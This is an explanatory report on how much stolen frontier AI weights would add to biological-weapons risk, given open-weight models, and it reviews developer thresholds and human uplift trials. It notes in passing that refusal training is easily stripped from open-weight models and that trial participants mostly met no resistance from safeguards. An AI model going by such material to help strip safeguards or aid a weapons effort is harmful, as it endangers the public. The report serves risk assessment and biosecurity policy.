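# How much stolen frontier AI weights would add to bioweapons risk, given open-weight models

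## What the question is and what a reader needs to know first

An AI model's weights are the billions of numbers set during training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run the model. Several companies that build frontier models, the most capable models at a given date, keep the weights secret, partly because a capable model might help someone make a biological weapon. Other companies publish the weights of models that are nearly as capable. These open-weight models complicate the biological case for secrecy, because a thief gains only the capabilities that the open-weight models lack.

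Suppose intruders steal the weights of the leading AI model, and a group that wants a biological weapon later obtains them. The group already had public biological software, the scientific literature and a free, legally downloadable model that was a few months behind the stolen one at the time of the theft. The question is how much, if at all, the stolen weights improve the group's chances of getting a weapon. The biological argument for spending money on weight security depends on the answer, though there are separate arguments for it, such as the risk of cyberattacks.

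Researchers use the word "uplift" for how much a tool improves a person's success at a task, compared with a stated baseline. Marginal uplift is the uplift from stolen frontier weights when the baseline already includes open-weight models and public tools. The lag is the time between a closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it. Marginal uplift should generally be larger when the lag is longer.

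### What a stolen copy and a downloaded copy have in common

Users can reach a closed model only through its developer's service, while anyone may download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. "Open source" means something different, that the developer has published the source code. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compares a closed model to a helper whose company controls every interaction with the customer, and an open-weight model to a helper the customer can take home. The Chinese company Moonshot, which publishes the weights of its Kimi K3 model, concedes that the model still trails the best ones from Anthropic and OpenAI but claims that it beats some closed frontier models in certain categories.

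Developers limit harmful use by training the model to refuse dangerous requests, running classifiers (separate programs that screen questions and answers), monitoring use and banning accounts. Only the refusal training is stored in the weights. The other safeguards run on the developer's servers, so a thief who copies the weights does not get them. The refusal training offers little protection once someone else holds the weights, because it can be removed. A team at RAND, an American policy research institute, found that removing it from open-weight models was easy and cheap, and there is no obvious reason why a stolen model would resist this better. To learn what a thief could obtain, developers test a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training.

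Developers also lose the ability to monitor misuse when people run a model on their own machines. In *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026), Anthropic describes misuse of its Claude models, including biological misuse, that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and says it passed intelligence to the authorities where appropriate. Anthropic could do this because the models ran on a system it oversees. It could not have seen what the same people were doing with a stolen copy of Claude, just as the developer of an open-weight model could not have. A stolen model and an open-weight one are therefore about equally free of control, so for a group that has both, the stolen one adds only what it can do better.

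### The path to an attack, and where a language model could help

A biological attack has roughly six stages: forming the intent, planning the attack, acquiring materials, doing the laboratory work, producing the agent in a usable quantity and form, and releasing it. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at RAND, calls getting information out of a model "one small step" in this process and says there are technical, operational and motivational barriers throughout.

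A language model helps most where the obstacle is knowledge, so its most obvious uses to an attacker are in planning and in preparing laboratory work. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic preparedness, rejects the early sceptics' argument that a chatbot could tell an attacker nothing that a search engine could not. He says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that there is a "stark qualitative difference" between asking a question and getting a synthesised answer, and hunting for the pieces and probably failing to find them. A model can also write out protocols and help with troubleshooting, provided the user knows what to ask. But open-weight models offer the same advantage over a search engine, so it is a reason to take AI seriously in general and little evidence that stolen weights would matter.

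A language model can advise on the physical stages, but the user has to carry them out. The model cannot take delivery of materials, handle a culture or run experiments to find out something nobody has yet observed. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* treats access to laboratories and sensitive materials as a barrier, though not an absolute one. Transformer recounts that in 2017 scientists rebuilt a virus that is harmless to humans from DNA they had bought commercially. They were professionals, so the episode is little evidence of what an amateur could manage, but it explains the interest in having suppliers screen DNA orders. Screening still works if an attacker has stolen a model and can use it without restrictions, because the supplier checks the order regardless of where the customer got advice.

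Specialists disagree about how strong a barrier the laboratory stage is. The traditional view is that bench work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions don't convey. Brent and McKelvey (2025) challenge that view in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. They discuss a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb, along with earlier efforts to document how to produce viruses, and warn that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. The Norwegian case shows that a lone extremist can master difficult practical chemistry. It is weaker evidence about biology, which requires different skills, and one success doesn't show how many others tried and gave up. Trials that put novices in a real laboratory provide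 more direct evidence.

Releasing a weapon has its own difficulties. In 1995 the Aum Shinrikyo cult attacked the Tokyo subway with a chemical weapon and killed 14 people. David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, says the toll could have been far higher, but the cult had not worked out how and where to release what it had made. Götting points out that most evaluations test whether a model can guide someone through design and production in a laboratory, and that the operational side of weapon development is less well understood. Current models are already good at logistics, so a test confined to laboratory questions may miss some of the help they could give. As for intent, Guerra raises the possibility that a model could motivate someone to cause harm but offers no finding either way. She also says that the risk across the whole process is very hard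 to test, so researchers test single steps instead.

Biological design tools are specialised models or programs that predict or design biological sequences or structures. The best known is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Most of these tools are already public, but they are hard to use. The Transformer article describes how its writer, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, looked up a protein in AlphaFold's database and could make little of the results. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, expects that within a few years people will put biological questions to AI agents, which will run the specialised tools and explain the output in plain language. If he is right, part of the value of a stolen language model would be its ability to operate software that the thief could have downloaded anyway.

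### Who might attempt it

How much a model helps depends on who is using it. A lone novice has a motive and perhaps some science education, but lacks nearly everything else. A trained individual has worked in a laboratory but may know only one area of biology and has no colleagues to consult. A funded group can buy equipment and hire people, and may lack only a specialist with rare skills. A state has its own laboratories and staff and can buy materials without arousing suspicion.

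Biological attacks have been rare so far, apparently because few people have both the motive and the means. The United States alone produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences a year, according to Transformer, yet the deadliest biological attack in its modern history remains the series of contaminated letters that killed five people in 2001. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology takes this as a sign that people with the skills do not necessarily want to use them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, fears that there are many malicious people of ordinary ability, that AI will give them the ability they lack, and that one of them will eventually kill on a huge scale. The good record of trained biologists does not settle his concern, which is about people who are not biologists. But his argument assumes that a model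 would supply enough of what such people lack to get them through the physical stages, which nobody has established.

Non-state actors are the concern here because they have the most to gain from a model's expertise. A state with a serious weapons programme already employs people with that expertise. Guerra says that model safeguards might stop a lone actor but will not, on their own, slow such a programme, and that early detection and attribution might. If that is true of safeguards, it is probably true of weight security too, because a government that can recruit biologists would gain little in biology from a stolen model. The exception would be a state of modest means. Anthropic (2026) records that in March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs". States also matter because they might steal a model's weights, and copies might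 then spread to others.

### The thresholds that developers use

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards or security. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains the principle that if a model exceeds a certain level of capability, the company should introduce stricter measures against misuse and against theft of the weights.

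Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026, sets two thresholds for help with chemical and biological weapons, one for "non-novel" (known) weapons and one for "novel" weapons. Commentators, as in *CB Threat Models*, call these CB-1 and CB-2 respectively. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a comparable threshold, "High", for biology and chemistry together.

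| Threshold | Who receives the help | What the help achieves | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| CB-1 (Anthropic) | Individuals or groups with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Creating or obtaining, and deploying, a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage | No baseline stated |
| CB-2 (Anthropic) | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes | Designing and deploying a novel weapon with consequences like those of COVID-19 or worse | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
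| High (OpenAI) | "Novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Creating a known biological or chemical threat | Unlimited access to the tools available in 2021 |

The "novice" in the CB-1 and High definitions has some scientific training. High covers only help with creating the weapon, while CB-1 also covers help with deploying it. For CB-2, Anthropic asks whether a team could use the model to do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists, and suggests that "small" means hundreds.

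Anthropic adopted this wording for CB-2 in May 2026. Before that, the definition centred on assistance to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. Anthropic calls the change a clarification and believes that its earlier reasons for judging models to be below the threshold still apply. That may be so, but the two descriptions differ in severity. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, described damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19, while the July policy describes consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Anyone comparing judgements from before and after May should check which description Anthropic was using. OpenAI's definition may also change. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting the whole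 framework.

OpenAI and Anthropic both tie weight security to these thresholds. For models at High, OpenAI requires security controls that meet a matching standard. At CB-1, Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer take precautions against opportunistic theft. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that Anthropic judges several Claude models to have already reached CB-1. For CB-2, Anthropic recommends security at roughly the fourth of five levels on RAND's scale for protecting weights, which is much more expensive. Anthropic presents these as recommendations for the industry and says that it cannot commit to following them unilaterally.

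A developer's overall risk rating is a poor guide to how a theft would affect risk. In February, Anthropic rated the risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible" and the risk from novel ones low, with substantial uncertainty. The rating for known weapons took into account real-time classifiers, the vetting of exempted users and controls against theft, none of which would restrain someone who already had the weights.

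The last column of the table matters most for the stolen model. OpenAI measures High against tools from 2021, Anthropic offers models from 2023 as a comparison for CB-2, and CB-1 has no stated baseline. None of the three thresholds compares a model with the open-weight models that people can download today. A closed model could therefore reach High a month after an open-weight model did, and OpenAI would be right to announce it, even if a thief would gain almost nothing by stealing the closed model.

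## Setting up the comparison

How much risk a stolen model adds depends on what the group would have used without it, so the same model can seem to add a lot of risk against one baseline and almost none against another.

### Four baselines

The comparison is between two identical groups, only one of which has the stolen weights. If the other group has only its members' training and books, the gap between the groups reflects all digital help, from search engines to the stolen model. Hardly anyone deciding about weight security needs that figure, because no group works without digital tools any more, and the comparison attributes to the stolen model everything a web search would have found.

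If the comparison group has the internet but no AI, the study shows whether language models matter for biological weapons at all. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives internet access as its example of a baseline for uplift studies, and the one recent study it cites as showing substantial help from AI used that baseline. Such a result doesn't show how much of a closed model's help an open-weight model would also have provided.

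If the other group now has the internet, the best open-weight models and public biological software, the remaining gap is what the theft adds for people who could have downloaded everything else. Marginal uplift is defined against this baseline, which is the one that matters most for decisions about guarding weights.

The most generous baseline adds safeguarded access, meaning an ordinary account with the closed model's own service. The comparison then shows what an unrestricted copy adds for a group that could already use the same model with safeguards. If the safeguards block everything relevant, the result is the same as with open-weight models alone. If they fail often, the theft adds little except freedom from monitoring and bans. Bengio and colleagues judge that safeguards have improved but remain imperfect, and Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of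 Open Foundation Models*, warn against assuming that a closed release is intrinsically safer. This baseline is the hardest to specify because the developer can change the safeguards at any time.

The baselines mean little unless the group is specified. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, says that evaluations routinely leave this implicit and proposes describing attackers by technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A tool belongs in a group's baseline only if the group could use it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that running and adapting the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so a lone novice who can download one may still be unable to use it. But the same obstacle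 applies to a stolen frontier model, probably with more force, so a group that cannot run a large open-weight model will rarely be able to run the stolen one.

### The ratio and the difference

Let "everything public" stand for the internet, open-weight models and public biological software, and let P(success) be the chance that a particular group, making a serious attempt, ends up with a working weapon. Marginal uplift as a ratio is:

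P(success with stolen weights and everything public) ÷ P(success with everything public)

As a difference, it is:

P(success with stolen weights and everything public) − P(success with everything public)

The estimated effect of a theft depends on the baseline, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a group has a 2% chance of success with the internet alone, 3% if it also uses an open-weight model, and 3.3% with the stolen weights. The stolen weights make success 1.65 times as likely as it is with the internet alone, but only 1.1 times as likely as it is with the open-weight model, an increase of 0.3 percentage points. Without any theft, the open-weight model would already have made success 1.5 times as likely. The table adds invented figures for the two remaining baselines.

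| What the other group has | What the comparison shows | Its chance (invented) | Stolen weights, as a ratio | Stolen weights, as a difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | The effect of all digital help together | 0.5% | 6.6 | 2.8 points |
| Internet only | Whether language models matter at all | 2% | 1.65 | 1.3 points |
| Internet, open-weight models and biological software | What the theft adds to what anyone can download | 3% | 1.1 | 0.3 points |
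| All of these plus safeguarded access to closed models | What an unrestricted copy adds to a supervised one | 3.1% | 1.06 | 0.2 points |

Success at making a biological weapon is rare, and with rare events either the ratio or the difference can mislead on its own. If stolen weights raised a novice's chance from one in a million to five in a million, the ratio would be 5, but a million attempts would produce only four extra successes. The difference can hide a large relative change. An extra 0.3 percentage points is small for a group that started at 3%, but for a group that started at 0.01% it would multiply the chance of success by 31, a sign that the model had supplied something the group badly lacked. The ratio is also undefined for a group that has no chance without the theft, because it would require dividing by zero.

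The difference equals the baseline chance times the amount by which the ratio exceeds one. In the example, that is 3% times 0.1, or 0.3 percentage points. With the same ratio of 1.1, a skilled team with a 30% baseline chance would gain 3 points, and a novice with a 0.01% chance would gain 0.001 points. A model that helped everyone in equal proportion would therefore add most of its danger by helping the people who were already most likely to succeed. But a novice may gain proportionally more because he has more to learn, or less because he cannot tell good advice from bad.

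Analysts are more likely to borrow a ratio than a difference from an experiment, because the difference in percentage points depends on how hard the task was. If a better model makes volunteers 1.1 times as likely to finish a harmless laboratory task, an analyst can tentatively apply the 1.1 to a real attempt. The analyst also needs the baseline chance that a real attempt succeeds, which nobody has measured. The expected harm from a theft depends on the difference in the chance of success, the number of attempts and the severity of a success, so a difference of 0.3 percentage points could still justify spending if a success might cause a pandemic.

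An experiment could not directly detect a difference this small either. Telling 3.3% from 3% would take about 53,000 participants in each arm of a trial, by the usual standards of an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% risk of a false alarm. Telling 3.3% from 2% would take about 2,400 in each arm. Researchers therefore have to test easier tasks or single steps, at which people succeed more often, and infer the rest. The comparison with open-weight models is more useful for a decision about theft, but much harder to measure.

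### When only the closed model is good enough

The example assumes that the stolen model is slightly better at everything, but abilities may not improve so smoothly. An attempt might fail unless the group can solve one particular problem, which a model either solves reliably or doesn't. If neither the closed model nor the open-weight one can solve it, the theft doesn't help with that problem, even if the closed model scores much higher on exams. The theft also doesn't help with it if both models can solve it. If only the closed model can, the theft gives the group an ability it would otherwise lack until an open-weight model catches up.

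Suppose, again with invented numbers, that solving the problem raises a group's chance of success from 3% to 9%. The ratio is 1 before the closed model gains the ability, jumps to 3 when it does, and returns to 1 when an open-weight model catches up. If that takes eight months, a copy stolen on the first day keeps its full advantage for eight months, and one stolen six months later keeps it for two. The stolen copy does not improve after the theft. A group that needs the ability only in the second year of its project gains nothing from the theft, because by then it could download a model that has it.

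In practice, a model may solve a problem one time in three before it solves it reliably. An attempt also involves several problems, which models will master at different times. Physical work also limits how much a model's advice can help. If a group gets through the physical stages only 5% of the time, advice on the other stages cannot raise its overall chance of success above 5%.

An average gap between models is therefore a poor guide to marginal uplift. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the leading closed models are less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks. That gap could be harmless if open models can already provide everything an attacker needs, or if what the attacker needs is beyond the closed models too. But the gap could also include one decisive ability that only the closed model has. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis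 and Evaluation* (2025) describes a developer's framework whose thresholds depend on how far a model can "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, which is close to a test for such an ability.

### Where the comparison comes from

Researchers devised the comparison for decisions about releasing weights. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, summarises an earlier policy brief that suggested judging open models by their marginal risk, meaning their risk relative to closed models or existing technology. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues developed this idea into a six-step assessment. The analyst first identifies the threat and the likely attackers, then describes the risk without open models and the existing defences. The analyst then presents the evidence for the risk that open models add, explains how hard that added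 risk would be to defend against, and states the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven published studies of misuse and found six of the analyses incomplete. The study on biosecurity had covered neither the existing risk nor the evidence for an increase. They say such gaps don't make a study wrong, but a study that has them does not by itself show that open models increase the risk. They explain the dispute over biology by noting that open models can produce accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but much of that information is also on the internet. People who agree about what a model can write may therefore disagree about whether it is dangerous. In their own trial assessments, they found the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws and considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent.

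They mostly ask what an open model adds to a world that already has closed models and search engines. For a theft, the question is what a closed model adds to a world that already has open ones. Their method allows this comparison because they accept other baselines, including hypothetical ones.

The U.S. National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) adopted the idea in a July 2024 report on open weights. The report counts a risk from open weights as marginal only if it is greater than the risk from closed models, greater than the risk from other technology such as search engines, and additional to the risk from weights that are already public. NTIA included the last condition because weights are hard to "un-release," so restrictions work best on models that are not yet out. The condition also applies to theft, because better security at a closed developer does nothing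 about models that people have already downloaded.

NTIA (2024) recommended that the government monitor open models without mandating restrictions. The Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* lists a recommendation that the government assess how long open models take to match new capabilities in the leading closed models. NTIA also admitted a weakness in its method. Most research covers models that are already released, so evidence that would justify restricting a model may arrive only after its release. A developer worried about theft is better placed because it can test its own unreleased model alongside open models it has downloaded.

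Official reports now use the comparison with some caution. Bengio and colleagues present it as one way to make decisions about open weights, but call it complex in practice because it requires estimating what would have happened otherwise. Zhang calls marginal risk a central concept in many analyses but says results are hard to interpret without a shared baseline. Companies also use the comparison. For example, OpenAI compared its open-weight gpt-oss models with existing ones before releasing them.

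Tse and colleagues, writing for the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, go furthest in turning the comparison into rules. They consider the added risk minimal if a release only reproduces capabilities that are cheap and accessible elsewhere. They want the most intensive testing for open-weight models that exceed the best closed models, standard testing for those that match them, and lighter measures for those well below them. Z.AI publishes open-weight models and so benefits from the lighter treatment, though the reasoning is the same as NTIA's. Tse and colleagues also concede that most current evaluations don't systematically compare models with such baselines.

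### The objection from small steps

If each new model is judged only by whether it is much riskier than the last, the total risk can keep growing while every step looks negligible. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares this to boiling a frog. To continue the invented example, suppose ten more models appear, each giving the group 1.1 times the chance it had with the previous one. The group's chance rises from 3% to about 7.8%, almost four times what it was with the internet alone.

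Medical regulators face a similar problem when manufacturers keep updating approved software. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) reports a simulation in which each proposed update slightly worsened one of two accuracy measures and improved the other by half as much. When the simulated regulator compared each update only with the most recently approved version, both measures ended up significantly worse than at the start. Policies that compared each update with all previously approved versions kept the decline under control. The simulation shows that the choice of comparison can prevent such a decline, but not how often one happens in practice, because the updates were chosen to cause it.

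*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that a developer can pass any such test by taking smaller steps at the same overall pace. Risk also accumulates across developers, so if ten companies each raise it by 1% in a month, the total rises by about 10%. The post also calls the standard anti-cooperative, because developers who ought to agree not to build unacceptably dangerous systems can each point to the others instead. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from GovAI, reports that some developers' frameworks already let them weaken their precautions if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. GovAI still considers it sensible in general to compare risk with a baseline, such as a world in which the attacker has no AI model.

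Open and closed developers could also each point to the other's models to justify their own. An open developer can argue that its release adds little risk because closed models can already do more, while a closed developer can argue that a theft would add little because open models are nearly as good. Each may be right at the time, but together these arguments would allow both kinds of model to improve indefinitely without anyone taking responsibility for the total risk.

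The objection is weaker for weight security than for releases. A developer deciding how well to guard its weights isn't making anything public, and no amount of security will remove the risk from models that are already freely available. Marginal uplift is therefore the right measure of what security can prevent, even if the total risk is intolerable for other reasons. For releases, NTIA notes that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another one. Even if the gap between a developer's models and open-weight models is small today, it may not stay small. Bengio and colleagues expect that some measures, such as securing hardware supply chains and facilities, would take years, so a developer has to estimate the gap for the models it will have by then. One of them may have a decisive ability that open-weight models lack.

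One reply to the objection is to fix the reference date. If every new model is compared with, say, the tools of 2023, ten small steps show up as one large increase. OpenAI and Anthropic have done this for some of their thresholds, but *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers are inconsistent in saying whether their baseline includes the AI models already available. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that fixed standards could hold back a careful developer while others proceed with weaker safeguards, but it accepts that a moving baseline may let risk rise gradually. As with the developers' thresholds, open-weight models may already provide a large increase measured from a fixed date.

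An absolute limit on risk avoids having to choose a baseline date. Tse and colleagues propose suspending a release whenever the model crosses set "red lines", and they want developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold. But applying a limit on total risk requires estimating that risk, and Bengio and colleagues identify the step from demonstrated capabilities to risk estimates as a primary gap in the evidence. A developer could also stay within its own limit while other companies' releases pushed total risk above it. For judging whether the overall danger has become unacceptable, a fixed baseline or a limit is therefore more useful than a comparison with current open-weight models, which better shows what preventing a theft would achieve.

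The first *International AI Safety Report* mentions strengthening society's defences as another way to keep marginal risk low while models improve. Screening DNA orders is one example. If such measures halved every chance in the invented example, the chance would be 1.5% with the open-weight model and 1.65% with the stolen one. The ratio would still be 1.1, but the difference would halve from 0.3 to 0.15 percentage points, and so would the risk from the open-weight model alone.

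## Reading the human uplift trials

No ethical experiment can measure how often people succeed in making a biological weapon, so researchers give volunteers harmless tasks that need some of the same skills and compare those who have AI with those who don't. The largest laboratory trial of this kind, in the summer of 2025, found a smaller effect than most experts had predicted. A study of novices working at a computer found a much larger effect. In both, the people without AI had only the internet, so neither study shows how much more a closed model helps than an open-weight one.

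### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of large language model (LLM) assistance with 153 participants, run by a research non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. About four in five participants were undergraduates and half came from biological fields, so they had roughly the background of the "novice" in the OpenAI and Anthropic thresholds.

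The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and AI. The AI group could use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, with safety classifiers turned off. At the start, these models included o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. This access was closer to having a stolen model than an ordinary account would be. It may still fall short of access to a helpful-only model, because turning off classifiers does not remove refusal training.

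The participants attempted five tasks over 39 four-hour sessions. The three "core" tasks were keeping human cells alive in culture, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus that cannot reproduce by itself. The other two were measuring small volumes of liquid, as a warm-up, and measuring RNA. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and they had to choose supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

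The success rates for the single tasks come from the organisers' own summary, Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
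| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The last row shows what the researchers registered in advance as their main measure. Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed the core tasks, with dropouts counted as failures.

The AI group did better at four of the five individual tasks. Its largest lead was in cell culture, where it also succeeded about six days sooner on average. If AI made no difference, a lead in success rate at least that large would appear about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold. The lead was larger (80% against 62.5%) and met the threshold among the 128 people who attended nearly every session. This result calls for some caution because people who stay to the end may differ from those who leave, and the researchers tested several tasks without adjusting for the greater chance of a false positive.

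Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps and found the AI group ahead at 21 of them, all except the final step of cloning. (The organisers' summary counts 16 of 17, with the same exception.) This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because a person who gets far in a task adds to the count at every step along the way. A few good participants could therefore put their group ahead at many steps. A statistical model that treats each person's progress as a single result gave a probability of 81% to 96% that AI helped, depending on the task.

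The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include the companies that made the models. They were consulted on the design but had no authority over it. Advance registration and blind judging also made the result hard to bias.

### What nine completions can rule out

The AI group's completion rate was about a fifth lower than the other group's, a ratio of 0.79. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are reasonably compatible with AI having cut the chance of success to about a quarter or more than doubled it. Two more finishers in the AI group would have moved the ratio to 1.18.

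The trial makes very large effects unlikely. Completion rates were near 6% both with and without AI. The researchers had planned for 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) had expected 12% and 27%. The panel members' forecasts of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the result, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

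The trial was too small to detect moderate effects reliably. The researchers calculated that it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had about a 75% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds.

Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one model. It assumes that AI's effects on the tasks are related, so results from tasks that many people finished help to estimate the effect on tasks that few did. For a typical task of this kind, the model gives a ratio of 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 (the earlier interval also ends at 2.62, by coincidence) and about an 86% probability that AI helps. For the core sequence, the ratio is 1.32. The researchers added this analysis after seeing that completion rates were low, so it is less trustworthy than one fixed in advance.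 It also relies more on the easier tasks, where most of the successes were. It is still the best single summary of the trial. AI probably helped novices a little and is unlikely to have tripled their chance of success.

By the usual statistical standards, a trial would need about 1,500 people in each group to detect an effect of that size, a rise in completion rate from 6.6% to 9.3% (1.42 times as high).

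The averages also don't show who succeeded. If success at cloning and success at virus production had been unrelated, only about 3% of the AI group and 2% of the internet group would have managed both. The actual rates were two to three times as high, so the same few capable people probably did well at everything. These people would matter most in a real attempt, because an attack needs only one competent novice. The trial gives no sign that AI produced more of them, but with only four in one group and five in the other, it could hardly have detected an increase.

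The 6% figure is also not an estimate of a novice's chance of producing a dangerous virus. The participants' work was easier than an attacker's would be, because they had a fully equipped laboratory, never had to acquire materials or set anything up, and worked on separate, partly simplified tasks that they did not have to join into one project. But an attacker could spend longer than eight weeks of half-days and could become better at using AI. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models and whose staff helped to run the trial, says it is not yet known whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real effects. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst case.

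### Larger effects at the computer

Earlier studies asked people for plans and involved no laboratory work. In 2024, RAND had teams plan a biological attack with or without a language model and found no significant difference in how viable the plans were. OpenAI ran a similar study of GPT-4 that year with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Accuracy rose by 0.88 points out of 10 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. These results are now mainly of historical interest because later models are much stronger. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Developers' later trials with biologists also found larger gains on written tasks.

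Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested what people could do with models of roughly the same generation as those in the laboratory trial. The study came from SecureBio and the data company Scale AI. Its 57 novices worked on eight sets of difficult biology problems, some with only the internet and some with several AI models as well. They had up to 13 hours for the longest task.

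With AI, the novices' average accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, which is 3.4 times as many correct answers. The headline figure is 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but that interval is for an odds ratio, and 4.16 also fits an odds ratio better than a ratio of accuracies. The laboratory figure of 1.42 is a ratio of success rates, so 3.4 is the fairer number to compare with it. The gain on screen is still much larger than the gain in the laboratory.

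On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of troubleshooting questions about laboratory work, novices with AI scored 27.7%, novices without it 5.1%, and experts without it 22.2%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four question sets where the two groups could be compared. But they had up to an hour and a half for each of these questions, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes, so the extra time may explain part of their advantage.

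The evidence is also weaker than one would expect from a study with 57 participants. Ten people without a scientific background answered the questions in six of the eight problem sets, switching between working with and without AI. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds, mostly did one coding task each. The effect is large enough to be hard to dismiss, but it is less certain how much it would vary between novices.

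AI made no measurable difference in one of the eight sets, a long exercise in virology design. The group without AI scored 58% and the group with it 53%. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect this removed AI's advantage in finding it. Only about 15 people did the exercise, and a mistake in the instructions affected it, so the explanation is tentative. If it is right, AI helps novices partly by finding the right document quickly, and an open-weight model with a search tool might do that almost as well.

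The study is also relevant to the baseline that includes safeguarded access to closed models. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with AI showed no sign of difficulty getting past its safeguards. They inferred this from what participants wrote about their work, so the figure doesn't separate those who got around a refusal from those who never met one. It therefore doesn't measure how well safeguards resist someone with a harmful aim, but it does show that ordinary safeguards in 2025 let through most of the help these tasks required. A thief gains less from stolen weights where the safeguarded service already provides that help.

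### Why people gain less at the bench

Written tests measure only whether participants give correct answers, so someone who copies a correct answer from the model gets full marks. In the computer study, four in five of the AI users asked a model directly for answers to key questions. The models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them, which suggests that much of the measured uplift came from the models' own ability to answer the questions, and that the novices did not make full use of it. Laboratory trials also test whether participants can recognise that an answer is correct, apply it to the equipment in the room and carry it out.

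*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory that shows some of the losses. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless human protein. All ten had the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1. On the first attempt, three of the five with AI finished all the stages, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four with AI and three without, and a chemical test confirmed the protein for three with AI and two without. If AI had no effect, a first-attempt lead at least that large would still occur about one time in four. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which would tend to narrow the gap between the groups.

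The researchers learned more from watching people use the models. In preparatory sessions with a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice, its instructions often included pressing a red button on equipment that had none. Switching to o1 seemed to solve that problem, but users then complained that its long, detailed answers slowed the work down.

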